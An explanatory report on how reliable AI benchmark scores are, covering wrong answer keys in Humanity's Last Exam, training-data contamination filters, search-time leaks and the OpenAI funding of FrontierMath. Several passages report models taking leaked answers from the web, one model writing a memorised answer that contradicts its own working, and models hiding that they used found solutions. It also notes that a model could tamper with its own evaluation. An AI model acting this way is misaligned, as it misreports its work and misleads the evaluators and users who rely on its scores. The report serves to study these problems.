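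FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked all 321 text-only questions in these subjects, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released the questions that passed its checks as a smaller set, "HLE Bio/Chem Gold". Its audit came more than three months after the bug bounty closed, so the errors it found were still in the exam after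 the bounty.

In reply, Phan and colleagues ran their own peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as flawed if a single reviewer objected. They argue that one reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases a colleague knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options given.

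This explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%, though even the exam team's own count leaves nearly one in five of these questions in dispute. The defence is weaker when a question's answer rests on unpublished results and contradicts the published literature, because a model that reasons well from the literature will lose the point. The multiple-choice argument is stronger, since choosing the best available option is a fair task even if none is ideal. The question writers who were involved know their questions best, but they also have a prize or a co-authorship to defend.

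*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the reference solution separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question seemed flawed but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain" because the reviewers lacked the sources or expertise to settle them.

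Many revisions corrected formatting or the reference solution without changing the answer. Of the 1,832 questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at first, which make up about three quarters of the exam, about half had fully valid answers. The rest, roughly 900, had answers that were either wrong or impossible to verify. In mathematics and biology, most of these answers were definitely wrong, while in engineering and the humanities the reviewers mostly couldn't tell.

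Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on HLE-Verified than on the original exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original statement or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions and nothing else about the set changed, they make up between 18% and 33% of the exam. The reviewers could see the models' answers, which may have biased them. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the eight.

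| Audit | Questions checked | Method | Disputed or wrong | Most a perfect solver could score on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, before release | 200, from the whole exam | Students solve the questions, then discuss them with authors and organisers | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | 321, text-only chemistry and biology | Literature-searching AI agent and outside experts | about 29% | about 71% |
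| Phan and colleagues, in reply | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | about 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough | about 82%, or 75% |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | All 2,500 | Specialists, repeated model attempts and internal experts | 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | No single figure |

### The ceiling for a perfect solver

The last column follows from the way the exam works. A solver that is always right loses the point whenever the key is wrong, so its score is 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong keys. For other solvers, the score is:

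score = a × (1 − e) + m × e

Here a is the solver's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. For a solver that works independently, m should be close to zero.

If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and m is zero, a model that scores 55.5% answers about 66% of the questions with correct keys correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which Anthropic reports at 74.2%, the figure would be about 88%. Its score could then rise by only about 10 points, rather than the 26 that separate it from 100%. If 25% of the keys were wrong, it would already be answering about 99% of the remaining questions correctly.

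If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, even a model that answers every sound question correctly has to match about 35% of the wrong keys to score 90%. It could do this if it had seen the answer key in training or found it online, or if it shared a misconception common among specialists. Such a score could also mean that the auditors were wrong and the key was right, or that the grader was too lenient. To investigate, evaluators can count how often a model gives the original wrong answer to a question that HLE-Verified has corrected. Zhai and colleagues measured large gains on corrected questions, which suggests that the models of early 2026 were often solving them correctly but being marked wrong.

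This ceiling also casts doubt on a human score that news outlets sometimes give. Live Science says human experts score around 90% in their own fields. The *Nature* paper reports no such test, and 90% is hard to reconcile with experts disputing about 15% of the answers.

A model can reach a correct answer without really solving the question, and a short-answer key can't distinguish a proof from a well-chosen guess. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), specialists with PhDs examined 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to problems from this exam and from olympiad-style tests. They judged about 35% to be shortcuts, with rates of 46% in mathematics, 33% in chemistry and 27% in physics. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so another might have judged some of them differently.

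### HLE-Diamond

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists HLE-Diamond as a replacement for the original exam and describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The dataset's label places it in the Center for AI Safety's repository. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Images appear in 272 of them, twice the share in the original exam.

Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index. Each model answers once, without tools. A lower error rate would raise scores and a harder selection of questions would lower them, so a difference between a model's scores on the two versions isn't evidence of a change in ability. The 84.6% ceiling comes from an audit of the original questions, so it doesn't apply to HLE-Diamond.

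Phan and colleagues also plan HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. They intend researchers to switch to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

### Why published scores differ

About 14% of the original questions require the model to read an image. Some models can't, so evaluators test them on the text-only questions. Artificial Analysis uses these 2,158 questions for every model, and in August 2026 its highest score was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5 without tools. The score on the full exam could be quite different:

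full score = 0.863 × text score + 0.137 × image score

Claude Fable 5's full score would be 53.4% if it got 40% of the image questions right, and 47.9% if it got none right. The entry also lists the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so Opus may have answered some of the questions.

GPT-5 ranked first on the exam team's leaderboard for the full exam in August 2025, with 25.3%. Gemini 3 Deep Think's more recent score of 48.4% comes from a different evaluation.

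Tools such as web search and a program for running code can raise scores further. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest recent score with tools, 74.2%, which is almost 19 points above the text-only figure. Tools may not explain the whole gap, because the two scores come from different models and different evaluators. Code helps with long calculations. Search helps with obscure facts, but it may also lead a model to the exam's answers. The organisers used GPT-4o's search versions and Perplexity's Sonar models to help remove searchable questions, and a newer model may well find answers that those models could not. The score with tools is a better guide to how an assistant with web access will perform, while the score without them better measures what the model can do alone.

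Grading also affects scores, but less. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including this one, and more reliable grading slightly raised scores overall. Phan and colleagues warn that another judge or prompt may decide borderline cases differently, such as how precise a number must be, and ask evaluators to document which judge and prompt they used. In their tests, accuracy also varied with the amount of reasoning, rising with response length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and then falling. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models tend to write more when a question is harder.

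### What the calibration error measures

The exam also asks each model to state how confident it is in its answer, from 0% to 100%. A model is well calibrated if it gets about half of the answers right to which it gives 50% confidence. To measure this, evaluators sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = √( sum of (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

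Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer and 10% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 points, and o1 had 83. GPT-5 did much better, with 50, but was still badly overconfident. Training a model to report lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong can reduce this error without improving accuracy. On the August 2025 leaderboard, one model had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72 points, while another had an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34.

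The filter inflates these errors as well. In the earlier example, the old model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose its stated confidence was 70% on every question, which is perfect calibration. On the 300 questions that the organisers kept, its confidence is still 70% but it gets none right, so its error is 70 points. The errors of 83 to 89 for the four main filtering models therefore exaggerate how overconfident they are in general. But much of the overconfidence on hard questions is real, because DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not in the filter and still had errors of 72 to 75.

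Wrong answer keys have a smaller effect on calibration error. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a model that solved every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 15.4 points. The judge is also told to record 100% confidence when a model states none, which penalises models that don't follow the format.

### The dispute over Muse Spark 1.1

In July 2026 Meta made its Humanity's Last Exam score a headline result for its model Muse Spark 1.1, and critics accused it of a conflict of interest. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, led Scale AI while it was creating the exam. The 2025 preprint by Phan and colleagues lists him as a senior author, and the *Nature* paper credits him with senior supervision. The *Nature* paper also states that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety designed the exam together, ran the website that collected the questions and provided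 the funding.

*Nature* received the paper in May 2025. Wang moved to Meta in June, when Meta bought just under half of Scale AI, and *Nature* accepted the paper in November. The published version lists his affiliation as Scale AI and declares no competing interests. It is normal to list the place where the work was done, but readers had good reason to want to know that by November a senior author worked for a company whose models the exam would rank.

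Wang's role probably did not tilt the questions towards Muse Spark. The organisers fixed them in April 2025, before he moved and more than a year before the model appeared. The filter used 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none from Meta, and removed questions that those models could answer. This gives Muse Spark an advantage over them, but the rivals' newer models have the same advantage, and DeepSeek R1's score suggests that it is small.

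Access to unpublished questions is a more serious concern. About 13,000 questions passed the filter, but only 2,500 are public. Some of the rest are in the private set, and late contributors supplied enough questions for a second private set. A developer that trained on these questions would be well prepared for the public exam, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that it had done so. Wang's former job and Meta's stake in Scale AI make it reasonable to ask Scale AI who has access to the questions, though they don't show that Meta had it.

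The holdout set could at least help show whether Muse Spark was trained on the public questions. Phan and colleagues stated on the leaderboard that they did not report any scores on the holdout set. If they do, the Center for AI Safety would be a better choice than Scale AI to test Meta's model, and it would have to use questions that Scale AI's staff have never seen. Independent runs on the public exam can confirm that Meta reported its score accurately, but they can't show whether the model had already learned the answers.

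## Claude system cards: keeping test answers out of training and search

Only a developer can search its own training data for test questions, so everyone else depends on what it publishes about that search. Anthropic described its methods in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its five previous cards had left most ability scores to the launch posts. The new card included them, partly because many also matter for safety, and repeated the launch post's results, so a score inflated by leaked test questions would have appeared in both documents. In a safety assessment, such a score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This is safer than underestimating the danger because it leads to more safeguards.

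Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 partly on web pages from as late as May 2025. These could easily have included copies of GPQA, public since 2023, and the final version of Humanity's Last Exam, public since April 2025. Anthropic used three filters to remove test material and then searched the remaining data by hand.

### Exact and fuzzy matching

The simplest filter looks for exact copies. Anthropic scanned its training documents for test questions together with their answers, and removed every document that contained five or more such pairs. The company considers this effective for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA. The filter removes a file that reproduces the whole test but keeps a page that quotes only four questions, so all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond could get through if fifty websites each quoted a different four.

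For tests with longer texts, Anthropic added fuzzy matching, which also finds documents that resemble a test without copying it exactly. It breaks each test and document into 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive tokens) and drops any document with more than 40% overlap with a test.

A text of L tokens contains L − 19 of these runs, so a question of 100 tokens contains 81. Changing one token in the middle alters the 20 runs that include it, so 61 of the 81, or 75%, still match. Three changes spaced 25 tokens apart leave only 21 matching runs, or 26%, which is below the threshold. Light rewording can therefore get text past the filter, and a translation shares almost no runs with the original. A question shorter than 20 tokens has no 20-grams.

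The card does not specify what the 40% is a share of. If it is a share of the document, the filter would also miss many exact quotations. For example, a 100-token question quoted in a 1,000-token article accounts for 81 of the article's 981 runs, or about 8%, so the article would stay in the training data.

The multilingual test MMMLU consists of questions translated from MMLU, an older English test. A filter that searches only for the translated wording will miss the English originals. A model that has memorized an English answer may be able to use it in another language, so developers have to search for both versions.

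### Canary strings

A canary string is an arbitrary sequence of characters that a test's makers put in its files. The sequence should appear nowhere else, so a document that contains it probably also contains test material. Anthropic looked for two widely used canaries and dropped the documents that contained them, sometimes along with whole collections of related documents. Unlike text matching, this also works on reworded or translated questions if the string is still there.

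Copies of benchmark questions often lack the canary string. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and the uploaders had removed the canary. The official copies there are gated, so users must request access, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Someone who discusses a single question in a blog post is also unlikely to include the canary.

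### Which tests Anthropic called contaminated

After filtering, Anthropic searched the remaining data for descriptions of the tests and for fragments of their questions and answers. It reported low contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. The card gives no figures, so readers can't tell how low it was. On an exam with 2,500 questions, 25 memorised answers could add a percentage point to a model's score.

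The AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, was an exception. One of its 2025 questions involves a randomly chosen subset of the divisors of 2025. Contestants must find the probability that the subset is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it as a reduced fraction, and give the sum of the numerator and denominator.

Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if it contains at least one multiple of 81 and at least one multiple of 25. Twelve divisors are not multiples of 81, ten are not multiples of 25, and eight are multiples of neither, so the number of qualifying subsets is:

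2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The fraction 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237.

Opus 4.5 also reached 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the calculation had already excluded. This made its fraction 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model wrote out the addition and gave the result as 237.

Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. The transcript alone doesn't quite prove it, because a model can work out more than it writes down. But the company investigated and found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all got through its filters. The filters missed some of these documents because of differences in formatting.

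The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the same competition. Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score and referred readers to the earlier card for its methods. Opus 4.6 has the same May 2025 limit on its web data, so it may well have learned from some of the same pages. Publishing the score with a warning is reasonable in a system card, where they appear together, but people can easily leave out the warning when they copy the score into a comparison.

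To make leaks easier to remove, Anthropic asks test writers to add canary strings to their tests, and people who run the tests to add them to models' responses. The second request matters because AI companies train new models partly on text from older ones. In its summaries of its latest models, Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model that has memorised a competition answer could repeat it in such data, worded in a way that no filter detects.

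Filters also can't help when a developer deliberately trains on test questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer the rule that turns one grid into another. Anthropic first stated in the Opus 4.5 system card that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. It later corrected the card to say that it had combined the public training and test puzzles and used a new split of the combined set. It also replaced the chart's results on the public test puzzles with results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, on "semi-private" puzzles that the model had not trained on. Anthropic could make this replacement only because the foundation had kept some puzzles back.

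### Testing a model with altered questions

A developer can also look for memorisation in the model's answers. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chooses a method for each test based on whether it can write variants as difficult as the original questions. As with a holdout set, a much higher score on the originals than on the variants suggests memorisation.

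The AIME question shows how such a variant could work. Replacing 2025 with 675, which is 3³ × 5², changes the answer to 117, because 3,392 of the 4,096 subsets now qualify and 3,392/4,096 reduces to 53/64. The method stays the same, so a model that can solve the original should also solve the variant, while a model that relies on memory may still write 237. Replacing 2025 with 784 wouldn't help, because 784 = 2⁴ × 7² has the same exponents as 2025 and the answer would still be 237.

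A model can get any single question wrong, so an evaluator has to compare average scores across many pairs of questions and their variants. Some questions have no natural variant. For example, a question from Humanity's Last Exam about tendons in a hummingbird's tail tests one obscure fact, and a question about another bird would test a different fact that might be easier or harder to find.

Images need a different filter because they contain no text to match. The notes on Mythos Preview mention perceptual hashing, which gives each picture a short code based on how it looks. A resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code, so the filter can recognise it. For coding tasks, a Claude model compares each repair with the official one to look for signs of memorisation.

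### How often search finds the answers

Removing test answers from the training data doesn't stop a model with web access from finding them during the test. Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured this search-time contamination in May and June 2025 by testing three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, the full GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they recorded every page the agent retrieved and checked whether any was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

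| Test | Attempts per agent | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA, four attempts per question | 1,792 | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues give a summary figure of about 3% of questions. The rate is close to that for Humanity's Last Exam, but nearer 1% for SimpleQA. In one logged case, an agent calculated an answer, then found a different one in a copy of the exam and submitted that instead.

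On Humanity's Last Exam, finding a copy of a question was associated with higher accuracy, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and about 20 points for Sonar Deep Research. These gaps could partly reflect distinctive wording, which may make a question easier both to find and to answer. To rule this out, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which confirms that the copies were helping. On GPQA, finding a copy brought no clear overall advantage, and the effect on Sonar Deep Research appeared only in this second run.

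The effect on the total score is much smaller:

change in total score = share of questions affected × change on those questions

If the 15% drop is in percentage points, Sonar Pro's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about 0.5 points (0.0336 × 15). That would be about 13 fewer correct answers on the 84 affected questions, out of 2,500 in total. On SimpleQA, where 1.1% of questions were affected, the same drop would lower the score by less than 0.2 points.

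Half a point is smaller than the exam's sampling error, which is about one point for a model that scores 53%. But sampling error can move a score in either direction, while leaked answers mostly raise it, and repeating the test doesn't remove their effect. Half a point can also decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

Unless leaks have become far more common, they can't explain most of the gap of almost 19 points between the best recent scores with and without tools. A model that answers 55% of questions without help can gain at most 45 points on the questions where it finds a leaked answer. If it finds one for 3.4% of all questions, its total score rises by at most about 1.5 points.

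The true rate in 2025 was probably above 3%, because Han and colleagues looked only at page addresses. Their program counted an address if it contained "huggingface" and part of the test's name, so it missed copies on other websites and copies under unrelated names. In principle, it could also count unrelated pages, because it searched for Humanity's Last Exam using the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

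Further experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that other sites affected scores too. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA slightly, while turning off search lowered them far more. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Much of that gain must come from legitimate research. The scores also fell when the agents could use only pages from before each test's release, so newer pages helped. Some of these may have repeated the answers, but others may have contained new and useful information. Perplexity's date filter misses undated pages.

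The results differ between search tools. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews, so this may have been a technical limitation rather than a deliberate safeguard. The difference still affects comparisons, because a leak raises the scores of only the agents that can read it.

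### Blocked sites and reviewed transcripts

Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because each has gaps. The Opus 4.6 card describes such a system for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic tested the model on the exam's 2,500 questions once without tools and once with search, page retrieval and code. For the test with tools, Anthropic used a blocklist, a model that reviewed the transcripts, and human checks.

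The blocklist contains 27 patterns. The program removes the slashes from a page's address, converts it to lower case, and blocks the page if the result contains any of the patterns. The list covers all of Hugging Face and Scale AI's site, the exam's own site, and several sites where students share homework answers. It also covers the paper that introduced the exam and individual discussions on X, Medium and Hacker News. One pattern, "last-exam", blocks pages on any site if that string appears in their address.

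Many of the entries are single pages, which suggests that Anthropic added them as it found them. A blocklist works well against known leaks, but it can't block a page that nobody has found. It may also block useful material, since Hugging Face hosts much more than copies of tests, though this probably matters little for most of the exam's questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript and flagged those in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have taken an answer from a page about the exam. Anthropic staff read only the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases as incorrect, so they could catch false alarms but not cases that Sonnet 4.5 had missed.

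Sonnet 4.5 also graded the exam, so the same model decided both whether an answer was right and whether it looked suspicious. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, since a model with hidden aims could in theory interfere with its own test. The company found no evidence of such aims and did not consider the risk significant, but it expects the problem to grow as teams rely more on models under time pressure.

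### The corrections of February and March 2026

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's with-tools score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved review found three cases that the original had missed.

If the score comes from a single run, 53.1% of 2,500 questions is 1,327 or 1,328 correct answers. Three fewer would be 1,324 (52.96%) or 1,325 (53.00%), both of which round to 53.0%. Each question is worth 0.04 points, so the three cases together lowered the score by 0.12 points.

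In March, Anthropic also corrected its results on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and test | First score | Corrected score | Newly flagged cases | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | 3 |
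| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | 7, calculated from the scores |

In the runs with several agents, Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 flagged Opus questions, and the model still answered 8 correctly. Marking all 11 as incorrect would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Marking flagged answers as incorrect therefore probably understates what the model can do, but it takes less compute than rerunning the questions and gives the developer no chance to favour its own model.

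Each of these corrections is smaller than one percentage point, so they hardly change either model's results. It is less clear how much the review still misses. The Opus 4.6 card gives the number of cases that the improved review added but not the number that the original review had caught, so readers can't work out what share the original review missed. For BrowseComp with one agent, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring setup, so the lower scores in its charts still rest on the original review.

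A Claude model has also recognised a test during an evaluation and found its answers. Reviewers can expect more cases like this as models get better at searching, and a blocklist that worked for one model may not be enough for the next.

One alternative is to replace the live web with a fixed library of documents. In BrowseComp-Plus, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, every model searches the same set of about 100,000 documents that people have checked. No new page with the answers can appear in it, and all developers can test their models on the same material. However, a fixed library doesn't show how well a model handles the outdated, contradictory and badly organised pages found in ordinary use.

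Finding an answer does less damage if the model discloses its source. Anthropic measured how often its models used a solution without telling the user in programming tasks where they could find one, for example in a newer version of the software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Claude Opus 5.5.

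## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a developer it tests

A benchmark's makers can also keep their questions secret, which leaves little for a training filter or a blocklist to miss. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that it introduced in November 2024. But OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

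### The problems and how a program checks the answers

Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test that would last because older ones were becoming saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). More than 60 mathematicians contributed to its benchmark, FrontierMath. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the first problems.

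The problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as demanding undergraduate work or a mathematics olympiad, though solutions may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. They wrote each question by spending a few weeks on a small research project and condensing the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist needs several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest.

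A model answers by writing a short Python function that returns the result, often a whole number or an exact algebraic expression. A program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and scores the answer 1 or 0, so no second model is needed to judge it. The answers should be almost impossible to guess. Several models answered one public problem with 281,718,171,540, a number too long to reach by luck. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the problem contained a mistake, and this was the right answer to the question as worded. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model can still reach a correct answer through a shortcut, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far FrontierMath and similar tests measure reasoning.

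Epoch AI's harness lets the model run its own code and use up to a million tokens per problem, but forces it to submit an answer after 660,000. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept exceeding it, and then reran only some recent strong models. Older scores may therefore be too low to compare with newer ones.

Only twelve of the problems are public, but the rest are hard to keep secret during testing because an evaluator has to send them to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, on another company's servers for data security, but only OpenAI could host GPT-5.2 Pro.

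### From the commission to the apology

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November 2024 launch but received only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3.

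On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. Epoch AI then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems or had solutions to them.

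In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained in an online post that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. But by Epoch AI's own account, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Although some contributors heard this, many did not and so couldn't consider it when deciding whether to contribute.

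Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and that it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept its word, and a written agreement would have been easier to enforce but just as hard to verify. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly, including through data augmentation, such as generating new practice problems from the originals. By the time Meyer's article appeared, OpenAI had not told him whether it had used its access in training o3.

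### When the holdout set came into being

In his apology, Besiroglu referred to a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, called it "the holdout set we are developing". He believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run the model on that set. Epoch AI's clarification also describes the set as unfinished. It would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

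The holdout set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced the 25.2%. Epoch AI probably completed it by 28 February 2025, the date in the name of the version with 290 private problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, mentions the 50-problem holdout alongside OpenAI's access without noting that the holdout came later. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 problem statements and 237 of the solutions, which leaves 53 held out.

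Withholding only the solutions protects a benchmark less than withholding the problems too. OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the 53 problems, or run a strong model on each one many times and treat the most common answer as the probable solution. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 private problems along with their solutions.

### What access allows without training

A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can use it to choose among versions of a model. Suppose OpenAI had 20 versions of equal ability, each expected to solve 25% of 180 problems. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

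expected best score ≈ 25% + 1.87 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 180) ≈ 31%

Versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, which reduces the gain from choosing the best-scoring version. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be about 4 points instead of 6. The chosen version's expected score on new problems would return to 25%, so a large enough holdout set could reveal this inflation.

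Real versions of a model usually differ in ability. If OpenAI picks the one that is best at FrontierMath problems, it will probably also do better on the holdout, where the problems are of the same kind. Using the test to improve prompts and tools, or writing practice problems in its style, would probably raise the holdout score too. The model does get better at this sort of mathematics, but the comparison between companies is unfair because Anthropic and Google can't prepare in the same way. A holdout set can reveal memorised answers and lucky picks, but not this advantage.

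It also needs many problems to detect a difference. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it lacked. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the difference would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. On Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, solving 11 of 20 (55%), compared with 7 of the 28 that OpenAI had (25%). Epoch AI found neither difference significant, and for Tier 4 an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

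Perhaps the held-out Tier 4 problems are just easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs were also held out. A model from a company without access would help to separate the two explanations:

OpenAI's advantage = (A on known − A on held-out) − (B on known − B on held-out)

Here A is an OpenAI model, B is a model from another company, and "known" means known to OpenAI. If a Claude model also did 30 points better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, the difference would come from the problems and the formula would give zero. Epoch AI has the results it needs to calculate this for the models it has tested.

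### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

When Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, the score was much lower than OpenAI's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports Epoch AI's standings of September 2025, in which GPT-5 led with 24.83%, followed by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and o3. Epoch AI had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10%, so o3, which ranked lower, scored about 10% or below, less than half the figure OpenAI announced.

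Epoch AI says the gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computation, or different problems. OpenAI's run covered the 180 problems of November 2024, and Epoch AI's covered the 290 of February 2025. The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the 290 include those 180, and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The harness and the amount of computation probably account for much of the rest, unless the released o3 was a weaker model than the one OpenAI tested in December.

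None of these explanations involves cheating. The low score is mild evidence against cheating, because a model that had memorised the answers should have kept much of its lead in Epoch AI's harness. But the 25.2% score gave customers a poor idea of how the released o3 would perform under ordinary conditions.

### Was the arrangement defensible?

Original research-level problems are expensive, and Epoch AI argues that working with industry sponsors also gives a benchmark more influence in the field. Epoch AI's record since then supports its claim to independence. It published the low o3 score. In June 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 by 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4, and Epoch AI still published a Tier 4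 score of only 2%. OpenAI's access to the problems also allowed it to later find mistakes in them.
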